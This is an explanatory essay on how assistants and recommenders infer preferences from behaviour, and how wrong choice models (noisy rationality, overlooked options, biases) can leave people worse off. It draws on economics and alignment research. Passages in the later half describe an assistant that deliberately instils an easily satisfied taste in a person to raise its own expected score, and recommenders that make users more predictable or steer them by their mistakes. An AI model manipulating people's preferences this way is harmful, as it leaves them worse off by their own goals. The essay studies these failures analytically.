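# When help makes people worse off: assistants built on wrong models of human choice

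## What is an assistance policy, and how can it leave someone worse off?

An assistance policy is a rule that determines what a system does, suggests or sets on a person's behalf, based on what it has observed about them. A streaming service follows one when it chooses what to show on the home screen, and a thermostat follows one when it turns the heating down at eleven because the household usually does. Phone keyboards that suggest the next word and chat assistants that book a table without first asking which restaurant also follow assistance policies.

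The newest of these systems are general personal assistants. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) reported in late October that Meta's assistant, Muse, still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch, and that most people have no idea what to do with such tools. When users do not know what to ask for, the assistant has to guess what they want, largely from what they do.

An assistance system infers what a person wants from recorded behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or a turn of a dial, because no system observes wants directly. To get from behaviour to these inferred preferences, it uses a choice model, which is its assumption about how a person's goals, beliefs, attention and habits produce behaviour. The system then acts on the inferred preferences, and the person accepts the help, undoes it or doesn't notice it. The system records that response as new behaviour.

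The choice model is often an unwritten assumption. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, for example, assumes that people click on what they want. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) makes a similar assumption explicit and then criticises it. The paper describes an idealised recommender that has perfect data and aims only to serve its users. This recommender represents users and items as points in one space, treats closeness as "affinity", equates affinity with benefit to the user, and shows each user the closest item. The paper still calls its objective untenable, partly because a real recommender can only estimate preferences, and partly because people get value from using a service over a long time, not from one well-matched item.

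Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that every algorithm rests on a psychological model of its user, and that designers usually take from economics the assumption that behaviour reveals preference. They separate revealed preferences, which behaviour shows, from normative preferences, which are what the person rationally prefers. The two differ when habit, haste or the layout of a form drives behaviour, and a system that learns from that behaviour serves the revealed preferences instead of the normative ones. In their retirement example, employees save more when deductions come out of future raises than when they cut present income. An algorithm could infer that these employees like to save if it were trained on the first scheme, and that the same employees don't if it were trained on the second.

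Their piece is a short commentary, and most of its cases are illustrations. It does cite one measured result: Facebook users whom researchers paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks used the site 22% less afterwards and reported higher well-being, which suggests that part of the earlier use was habit. Morewedge and colleagues grant that behaviour may match normative preferences in any given case. Nor do they blame the profit motive alone, since non-profit organisations and governments fall short too. (A firm that tunes its feed for advertising revenue has the wrong target, a goal error, which is a separate fault from misreading how people choose.)

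### The noisily rational model

Much of the research on assistance relies on one choice model, the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. In symbols, the probability that a person picks option a is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

Here U(a) is the utility of a, which measures how good the option is by the person's own goals. The sum runs over every option b in the choice set, meaning the options the person noticed and could have taken. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the difference in their utilities. Someone who takes tea over coffee three times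 out of four has odds of 3 to 1, so at β = 1 tea's utility for them is higher by ln 3, about 1.10.

The formula has theoretical support. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it satisfies a choice axiom due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, so the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* as the description that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best.

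The formula's weakness is that it treats mistakes as random noise that averages out over many observations, which people's actual mistakes often do not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, anchoring, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, all of which push choices in a consistent direction. Under the formula, a consistent error is indistinguishable from a preference.

### Inferring the goal, then helping

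Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, runs the noisily rational formula backwards, from choices to rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse problem, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in 2000, is to start from the behaviour and find the reward function it was maximising. Jeon and colleagues describe the procedure using Bayes' rule. The system gives each candidate reward function a prior probability, multiplies it by how likely the noisily rational formula makes the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Candidates that make the observed choice likely gain weight. The formula's denominator requires the set of options the person chose from, but a person who simply acts doesn't list the options they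 considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system which has to guess this set may get it wrong and infer a worse reward function as a result.

Inferring what a person wants helps them only if the assistant acts on it. A robot that learns by observation that its owner wants coffee in the morning should bring the owner coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as the human acts. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human's actions teach the robot what the human values. In one of the paper's examples,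 a human makes two office supplies, after which the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples. With the robot learning from them, they do better to make one of each. This gives up 0.02 at first but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50 to the human, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

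People may therefore behave differently once help is on the way, so an assistant needs a choice model both to interpret what the person has already done and to predict what they will do when the help arrives. The model can be wrong about either.

Recent work on language-model assistants openly uses one model for both jobs. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the decision whether to ask a clarifying question as an assistance game. They use a single user model to infer the intention behind a request and to simulate the user's answers and corrections. They write that a solution amounts to "optimal assistance with respect to the user model", and that the model has to be reasonably realistic for actual users to benefit.

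Leaving one factor out of a model of users can make an assistant wrong about both what they will do and what they want. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who tends to accept a proposed edit when its gain in value outweighs the effort of checking it, which grows with the size of the edit. An assistant that leaves out this effort will expect programmers to accept a large, sound rewrite of their code. When they reject it because it would take too much effort to check, the assistant will infer that they disliked the result.

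A near-rational model can be far off as a forecast of what people do. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft. For this they needed a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person during training or testing. One candidate, which approximated noisy rationality, had finished 79% of a house on average after three minutes, while real players had finished 25%. Another candidate, which combined imitation of recorded play with planning, had finished 26%, and the researchers chose it to train their assistant.

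### A worked example: the burger and the salad

Suppose a canteen app learns from one person's lunch orders. The burger is first on the menu, so the person always sees it. The salad is further down, and they see it on 40% of days. When they see both, they choose the salad 75% of the time, and we assume the other 25% are mistakes. They therefore order the salad on 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of days and the burger on 70%.

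On days when this person can see both dishes, they are three times as likely to choose the salad as the burger. With β = 1, the salad's utility for them is therefore ln 3 = 1.10 higher than the burger's. If the burger's utility is 0, the salad's is 1.10.

Suppose the app instead uses the noisily rational model and assumes that both dishes are in the choice set every day. From a record of 70 burgers and 30 salads, it infers that burger is better by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Another thousand lunches would only make that estimate more precise. Adjusting β would not help either, because a smaller β makes the estimate larger and no positive β puts salad ahead. β matters a good deal in other settings. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference,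 and that learning β from the person's behaviour lets the formula approximate many systematic biases. But β cannot supply a missing fact about what the person saw.

That fact is that the person notices the salad on only 40% of days. Someone who orders salad 30% of the time might read the whole menu and prefer burger, or might see the salad on 40% of days and prefer it 3 to 1. With this order history, salad is the better dish for anyone who notices it less than 60% of the time. The order history would be the same in both cases, so the app needs evidence about attention from another source.

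Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe the same problem in a supermarket. A shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, plainer one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The paper found that, in the extreme case, assuming the wrong set of options leads to the opposite of the correct inference.

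Back in the canteen, the app starts to help.

| What happens at lunch | Average utility | Change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| No app; the person orders alone | 0.33 | none |
| App pre-orders burger | 0 | −0.33 |
| App points out the salad; the person chooses | 0.82 | +0.49 |
| App pre-orders salad | 1.10 | +0.77 |

Alone, the person gets a salad worth 1.10 on 30% of days, for an average of 0.33. The app with the naive model pre-orders the burger, which reduces that average to 0. The app has no hidden sponsor, and its only aim is to get the person a better lunch. With the right choice model, the same aim leads it to order the salad, which raises the average to 1.10.

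The zero in the burger row assumes that the person eats whatever arrives. If they still opened the menu and changed the order on exactly the days when they would have picked salad, the average would return to 0.33 and the pre-order would do no harm. If they did so on half of those days, they would average about 0.16. A designer who counts on such corrections is relying on the choice model again, this time to predict how the person will respond to the pre-order, and this person overlooks the salad on most days even with the menu open.

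The comparison also depends on the assumption that the 25% were slips. If the person actually wanted a burger on those days, a daily salad would go against their wishes one day in four, and pointing out the salad would be the better policy.

### Net harm and the unassisted baseline

The unassisted baseline is how well the person does, by their own goals, without the system. Net harm is how far the assisted outcome falls below that baseline. The burger pre-order causes a net harm of 0.33 a day.

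Researchers measure regret, the distance from the best possible outcome, more often than net harm, and the two can differ widely. Pointing out the salad leaves the person 0.27 short of the best outcome, yet far better off than before. An assistant with tiny regret can still cause net harm if the person already does nearly as well as possible without it.

Whether someone is worse off depends on the baseline, and philosophers of harm have argued at length about how to choose it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count an outcome as harm only if it falls below a default level. If Batman thinks of giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin has missed a benefit, but nobody would say that Batman harmed him. If Robin is his caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is that he gets them, and Batman harms him by keeping them. In *Counterfactual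 harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) likewise hold that a question about harm has no answer until someone states the default action or policy. An assistant is offered as a help, so the natural default is the person without it. This comparison can be made in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues had participants build the same house alone and with assistants, and their own assistant reduced the number of building actions that people needed.

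Advice can also cause net harm, even though the person makes the final decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the effect of advice as the most an ideal user could gain from it minus a penalty for how the actual person uses it. When the penalty is larger than the gain, the person does worse than they would alone. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning what they like, and reports that an assistant that ignores this learning can do worse than no assistant.

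Advice can lead to worse decisions even when the person uses it correctly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision maker who reasons perfectly but must spend time or effort to get more information. In their example, treatment benefits a patient in a severe state, slightly benefits one at low risk, and injures one with a contraindication. Without the AI, the decision maker gathers diagnostic information before deciding. The AI's advice can seem decisive enough that they stop gathering information, which lowers the average quality of the final decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen with three possible states but not with two. Their measure leaves out the effort that the decision maker saves. That saving doesn't benefit a patient who only bears the result, so the patient is worse off on average. A person deciding for themselves might think the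 time saved is worth the drop in decision quality, in which case the advice would cause no net harm.

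## How does misreading how people choose differ from misreading what they want?

The canteen app pre-ordered burgers for someone who preferred salad, because it misread their order history. A second app might also pre-order burgers, but because the canteen earns more on them. The person gets the same lunch either way, but the two apps need different fixes.

We can tell the two faults apart by working out what the system would do if it kept the same goal but had the true model of how the person chooses. If the harm would disappear, the choice model was at fault; otherwise, the goal was. The true model has to cover both what produced the person's past behaviour and how they will respond to the help.

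Given the true model of how the person chooses, the first app pre-orders salad and the harm disappears, so it had a choice-model error. The second app still orders burgers with the same model, so it has a goal error, which a better model of choice doesn't fix.

An assistant with the wrong goal can do more harm if it has a better model of how people choose. For example, if a video platform earns money from viewing time and its users often watch for longer than they meant to, a more accurate model of their habits would help it find clips that keep them watching. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Paul Heidhues, Mats Köster and Botond Kőszegi analyse a related case, where online intermediaries direct shoppers towards products they are likely to buy. They conclude that steering based on good information about a shopper's mistakes is typically harmful, and sometimes extremely so.

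A system can also misread both how people choose and what they want. Correcting its model of how they choose then removes only part of the harm, and removing the rest requires changing what the system aims for.

### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the true model

The canteen's order history was not enough to establish how the person chose, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is whatever turns wants into behaviour, biases included. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what they do in every situation:

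p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to infer p and R from it, but very different pairs give the same π. Each row below would produce the canteen's record of 70 burgers and 30 salads.

| What the person wants | How they choose | Best pre-order |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, by 1.10 | Notices the salad on 40% of days; usually picks the better dish they notice | Salad |
| Burger, by 0.85 | Reads the whole menu; usually picks the better dish | Burger |
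| Salad, by 0.85 | Reads the whole menu; usually picks the worse dish | Salad |
| Neither | Follows a fixed rule: salad three days in ten | Makes no difference |

The third row works because β and U enter the noisily rational formula only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this. They define −p as the planner that treats any reward as p treats its negative, so if p applied to R gives the policy π, −p applied to −R also gives π. A perfectly rational agent with reward R and a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R therefore act identically. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour by a fixed rule.

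More data can separate some of the rows. If the canteen moved the salad to the top of the menu, the person in the first row would order it 75% of the time, and the person in the second row would still order it 30% of the time. But more data can't separate the first person from someone who dislikes salad, overlooks it just as often, and tends to pick the worse of the dishes they notice, because both people's orders would shift in exactly the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

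Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so any pair that fits must contain at least roughly as much information as the behaviour. The rule-follower barely exceeds that minimum, because its planner is a copy of the behaviour with a few lines of code added. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the original.

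A realistic account of a person is probably much longer than the rule-follower's, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann ask, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call the claim that the realistic account is longer a conjecture, and concede that someone could contrive a programming language in which the realistic pair came out shortest. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more alarming because an assistant that settled on the reversed pair would work to give people the opposite of what they want.

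Nobody who designs a thermostat believes that its owner longs to be cold and fails at it every evening. But the designer's reason for ruling this out does not come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, and infer that people must share many of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. They hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will do the rest. In the canteen, the assumption that people usually pick the better dish they notice eliminates the last two rows of the table, and moving the salad then separates the first two. (This leaves out someone who simply likes whatever is at the top of the menu, a possibility that some economists take seriously.)

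Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she had judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and therefore which goal she had. This still assumes that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and human brains have no such labels.

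### Learners, households and changing tastes

The substitution test works fairly well for a person who is still learning what they like. Someone new to jazz plays a bit of everything, and a music service that treats each play as a settled preference will misjudge them. The service could keep the same aim and make better suggestions if its choice model allowed for people trying things out. This is a choice-model error, provided there is a fact about what the person would like after enough listening.

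Suppose two people share a thermostat. One sets it to 19 degrees and the other to 22, but its model attributes both settings to a single erratic owner who wants 20.5. With the true model, the thermostat could give each person the right temperature when they are home alone. When both are home, no choice model can determine how much each person's comfort should count. Any remaining harm comes from that decision about goals, so a designer has to run the test separately for each person.

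Cases where the system itself changes people's tastes are harder. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. The true model of how users choose would include this effect, but it wouldn't determine whether serving their goals means the goals they had before the change or the ones they have afterwards.

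Armstrong and Mindermann show how an assistant could end up changing a person's tastes even when its only aim is to satisfy the person. Suppose the assistant assigns 99% probability to only the person's original tastes counting, and 1% to any taste it instils counting too. If it leaves the person alone, they get 10 by their original tastes. Instilling a very easily satisfied taste would reduce that to 9.9, but would be worth 100 if the new taste counts. The expected value of instilling it is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.8, which is more than 10, so the assistant does it and leaves the person worse off by their original tastes.

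Ashton and Franklin would decide such cases by meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe app that changed this taste would be helping. Someone who considers reality television a guilty pleasure may not want a feed to make them like it more. Ashton and Franklin make this proposal in a short position paper without experiments, and they acknowledge that a recommender might learn to change meta-preferences too.

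### Temptation, and what economists count as a mistake

Suppose someone takes candy when they could have had an apple. If the candy was a lapse, an assistant that keeps ordering it has misread how they choose. An assistant that orders apples makes the same kind of mistake if the person just likes candy. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe another possibility, in which the person would be happiest with an apple and no candy on offer, because resisting candy is unpleasant. But they never ask anyone to take the candy away, because asking would admit weakness, so they behave exactly like someone who feels no temptation. Economists disagree about how to choose between these descriptions, and about whether one of them has to be right.

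Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare from choices without speculating about the goals behind them. They set aside features of the setting, such as the order of a menu, that may sway a choice but should not matter to someone evaluating the result, which they call ancillary conditions. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation never forms a cycle, so it always identifies at least one best option in a finite set.

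The relation doesn't rank options when choices conflict, so if someone picks the apple a week ahead but the candy when the moment comes, neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choice patterns alone cannot settle which choice to trust. They also think it doesn't help to ask the person which choice to respect, because the answer is just another choice made at a particular moment. The same objection applies to Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences.

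To reach more verdicts, Bernheim and Rangel discard "suspect" choices, in which the person misperceived their options through inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast. Evidence that a choice is suspect can come from something other than choices, such as a test of what the person knew. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road and are sometimes injured or killed. The visitors' behavior isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. On this account, a mistake is a suspect choice that contradicts the person's non-suspect choices.

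By this demanding standard, an assistant harms someone only when it gives them an outcome that their sound choices unambiguously rank below what they would have had alone. In the canteen, the days when the person overlooked the salad are excluded as suspect. On the remaining days they still took the burger one time in four, so neither dish is unambiguously chosen over the other. The standard therefore can't settle whether the burger pre-order harmed them unless someone can show that those burgers were mistakes too. Going by the majority of choices would settle it, but Bernheim and Rangel distrust that rule, partly because people may choose well only in a rare setting.

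In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin try to identify the mistake and then correct for it. They start with a choice where the preference is obvious. A person has watched a fair coin land heads six times. They can bet on heads, with a 55% chance of winning a dollar if heads comes up, or on tails, with a 45% chance of winning a dollar if tails comes up. They bet on tails. If they want the dollar and don't care which way the coin lands, they must believe that tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. After another six heads, the same person arranges to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads. Since they expect tails, they must like blueberries more. The choice reveals their preference, even though it was a poor way to get blueberries.

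An outcome can count as harmful even if the person would have picked it themselves, because it is compared with what they would have picked without the mistake. By this standard, the burger pre-order is harmful if separate evidence shows that the person overlooks the salad. The method works best for beliefs that an outsider can check. Beliefs about temptation are harder to check, and Kőszegi and Rabin admit that, in simple settings, a naive belief in one's own willpower can look the same as a rational dislike of restraining oneself.

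Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that people must have complete and consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. They count Kőszegi and Rabin's method as an example of this approach, and Bernheim and Rangel's pruning of choices as close to it.

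Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this knowledge may still not make either one better overall. He also feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent dish, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would violate by following it. If they are right, Joe's inconsistency isn't an error, and there is no hidden ranking of cake and fruit for an assistant to discover.

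So the question of whether Joe was worse off with the fruit may have no answer. Infante and colleagues don't apply this to every choice. They accept that it is reasonable to say households make a mistake when they pay more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. An assistant that steered households to the more expensive tariff would plainly harm them. The canteen customer seems to fall between Joe and these households, though closer to the households, because the customer usually picks salad when they notice it, whereas Joe sees both dishes and chooses by position.

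In cases like Joe's, Infante and colleagues would allow a designer to remove inconsistencies from a person's choices so that a model can use them, as long as nobody presents the result as what the person really wanted. The substitution test then no longer works, because there is no true preference for the replacement model to recover.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification does not need an inner agent. Beck bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it is less clear that it helps with Joe, since always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are equally consistent.

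### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Applied economists have gone ahead without waiting for agreement. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, a guide to measuring welfare when people pursue their goals imperfectly, Rees-Jones (2024) writes that the value of the approach no longer has to be taken on faith. Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, made an ambitious attempt to estimate goals and choice processes from the same data. Part D is the American programme through which older people buy subsidised prescription drug insurance. In 2009 they could choose from about 50 plans in each region.

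The starting point is a formula from earlier work on the programme, in which a plan's utility to a consumer is

U = w₁ × premium + w₂ × expected out-of-pocket cost + w₃ × variance of that cost + w₄ × financial details + w₅ × quality + noise

With the kind of noise that Keane and colleagues assume, this gives the noisily rational model. Someone who reasons well about money should have w₁ = w₂, because a dollar spent on premiums matters as much as a dollar spent at the pharmacy. They should also have w₄ = 0, because a deductible matters only through its effect on total cost and risk. The earlier study fitted one set of weights to everybody, found that these conditions failed, and argued that up to 70% of older people were choosing plans that were not optimal for them. Keane and colleagues object that if consumers differ, the conditions could hold for every consumer and still fail in the pooled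 data.

Keane and colleagues instead use the data to sort people into three types, with tastes that vary within each type. One type meets the conditions. Another works out expected costs correctly but gives premiums too much weight. A third, which they call confused, responds to financial details that should not matter. People with Alzheimer's disease or depression were more likely to belong to the confused type, which is some evidence that the label identifies real difficulty in choosing rather than an unusual taste. They then split the estimated utilities into true preference and confusion, and use the true preference part to measure what people lose.

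The split depends on conditions such as w₁ = w₂, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. These are easy to accept for money, but less so for an insurer's brand. Keane and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of how many people chose a dominated plan, meaning one that was worse than some available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. If people care only about premiums, out-of-pocket costs and risk, 75% of them chose such a plan in 2006, but if they also care about the brand, only 20% did. The other 55% chose plans that were dominated only if the brand is ignored. An assistant that moved them to the cheaper plan would correct a mistake if the brand means nothing to them, but might take away something they valued if it does.

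## Which errors about choice distort the inferred preferences most?

No system has an exact model of how its user chooses. Some errors in the model barely affect the inferred preferences, while others reverse them. Researchers can't easily tell which errors are which by studying real people, because they need to know a person's true preferences to check the inferred ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people doesn't solve this, since the experimenter would still have to assume something about how people's biases affect their answers. Their experiments therefore use simulated people whose rewards and biases the researchers chose. Most of the evidence on this question comes from simulations like these.

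### Biases in planning

The simulated people plan over many steps, so they have to consider what an action leads to as well as what it brings at once. A perfect planner values each situation s by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow action a, and P is the probability of each. The reward r is what the person gets from this step, and V(s′) is what they can expect from s′ onward. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now.

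Chan and colleagues write each bias as a change to one part of this equation, with a parameter for its strength.

| Part changed | What the person does | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Usually takes the better action, with random slips | Noisy rationality |
| The probabilities P | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain | Illusion of control |
| The probabilities P | Gives good outcomes extra weight | Optimism |
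| The reward r | Weighs losses more heavily than gains | Loss aversion |
| The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total | Duration neglect |
| The discount factor γ | Gives later rewards too little weight, or none beyond a few steps | Short-sightedness |

One example is a walker on a small icy grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. Suppose the nearer reward is worth 1 and the farther one 4, and the walker plans only four steps ahead. The farther reward is more than four steps away, so the walker ignores it and heads for the nearer one. A system that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the farther one, or more. But the walker would have taken the same path whatever the farther reward was worth, so the path gives no information about its value. A system that modeled the four-step limit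 would infer that the nearer reward is worth something and remain uncertain about the other.

Chan and colleagues then measured how much such mistakes cost, using 20 small random planning problems and a driving simulator. They compared a system that knew each person's bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption made far more difference than the choice of bias did. Sometimes it was so harmful that the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. (They fixed the noise parameter β at 10 in the noisily rational model, so a lower β might have reduced some of this loss by making the system less confident.)

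A person's preferences can be easier to infer when they have a bias that the system knows about. In the driving simulator, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether or not they liked speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead behaved differently if they liked speed, leaving the road to overtake. Guessing evenly among the four possible reward functions would score ln 4 = 1.386 on the paper's measure of error. The system scored 1.383 with the seven-step drivers and 0.690 with the three-step drivers. In the random problems, every bias except loss aversion made inference better than perfect rationality did, at some strength and given enough data.

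The system needs a precise model of the bias to get this benefit, but a rough one is often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the simulations, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a system that modeled people as short-sighted but used the wrong formula. A designer may therefore gain more from finding out whether users look only a few steps ahead than from measuring exactly how many.

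### Options the person never considered

Someone can plan well and still mislead a system that is wrong about which options they considered, like the shopper who bought peanuts in a flashy packet because they had overlooked the plain one. To see how harmful these choice-set errors are, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from the set they had considered, and a robot inferred their preferences while assuming a different set. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes.

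| Class | Did the person consider the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some routes the person considered | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds routes the person never considered | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds routes the person never considered | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

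Regret here is how much worse the robot performs, measured by the person's true reward, than it would if it knew the right set. Negative regret means the error helped. The median was zero in every class, so the robot's mistaken belief often made no difference to its performance. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7, compared with a maximum of 1.6 for B2.

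Errors are mild when the person considered the best route. They then choose it from either the set of routes they considered or the set the robot assumes they considered, so swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that these losses and gains cancel out on average if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Their experiment met this condition because they drew the sets at random, but real oversights tend to go in one direction. For example, shoppers miss plain packets more often than flashy ones.

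The robot infers the opposite of a person's true preferences when their choice is the worst option in the set it assumes they had. In one B3 example, a person considers two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set omits the rejected route and includes several shorter routes with less lava. The person's route is the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that they prefer more lava and longer routes.

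B2 errors usually can't go this far, because the robot's set includes everything the person rejected, so it contains at least one option worse than their choice. The peanut shopper is an exception. They noticed only one packet and rejected nothing, so their purchase was the worst option in the robot's set.

This matters for the paper's advice to assume a large choice set when in doubt, because that makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. The advice fits the averages in the table, but the robot in the supermarket assumed a larger set than the shopper's and inferred the opposite of the shopper's preference. Freedman and colleagues also give an example in which one extra route is enough to cause a large error. A person takes the word "goal" to mean the end, and so considers only routes that finish at the goal square. The robot assumes they also considered and rejected a route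 that avoids the lava. This error produced a regret of 0.666, about three times the B2 average. Assuming a large set is safest when the designer has reason to think that people noticed the best option.

### False beliefs about how the world works

People can also consider every option and still choose badly because they are wrong about what their actions will do. A driver who brakes too late on ice probably doesn't want to crash. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated people who moved around a grid with false beliefs about where each move would take them. Standard reward inference, which assumes that people know how the world works, failed to recover what these people wanted. Inference succeeded when the researchers estimated the false beliefs and accounted for them.

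They estimated people's beliefs by watching them perform tasks with known goals and looking for the rules of movement under which their actions would have made sense. One task is not enough, because any move would make sense to a person who believed that every move led straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules out that explanation. The researchers also tried estimating beliefs and rewards together, without known goals. This did better than random guessing but much worse than the method with known goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards would suggest.

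Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, the players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have been closer to ideal if the game ran more slowly. The researchers used this estimate to translate each player's key presses into the thruster commands that would produce the movement the player seemed to expect. With this help, the players succeeded significantly more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

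The improvement suggests that the algorithm had learned something about what the players were trying to do. It is less clear whether it had found a false belief about gravity. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower game would also suit players who judged gravity correctly but couldn't react in time.

### What the damaging errors have in common

The short-sighted walker and the peanut shopper both reliably do something that isn't best for them. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of error makes the noisily rational model fail. Given unlimited data, the model identifies the best course of action if people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, however their remaining choices are distributed. The guarantee fails if there are preferences for which people most often do something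 else. The proof's only other assumptions are that people take every action at least occasionally and that the system knows their discount factor and how the world works.

In the canteen, the app would have inferred the right preference if the customer had noticed the salad on more than two-thirds of days, because they would then have ordered it more often than the burger. Some inattention is therefore harmless, but too much makes the app infer the opposite preference.

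A system that has to weigh two imperfect options against each other needs a full ranking of the possible courses of action, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate show that the noisily rational model is much more fragile when the full ranking has to be right. It tolerates a wrong value of β, which only rescales the rewards, but no other error. This result also assumes unlimited data. With only a few observations, too high a β makes the system overconfident, which may be why other researchers have found that overestimating β is harmful.

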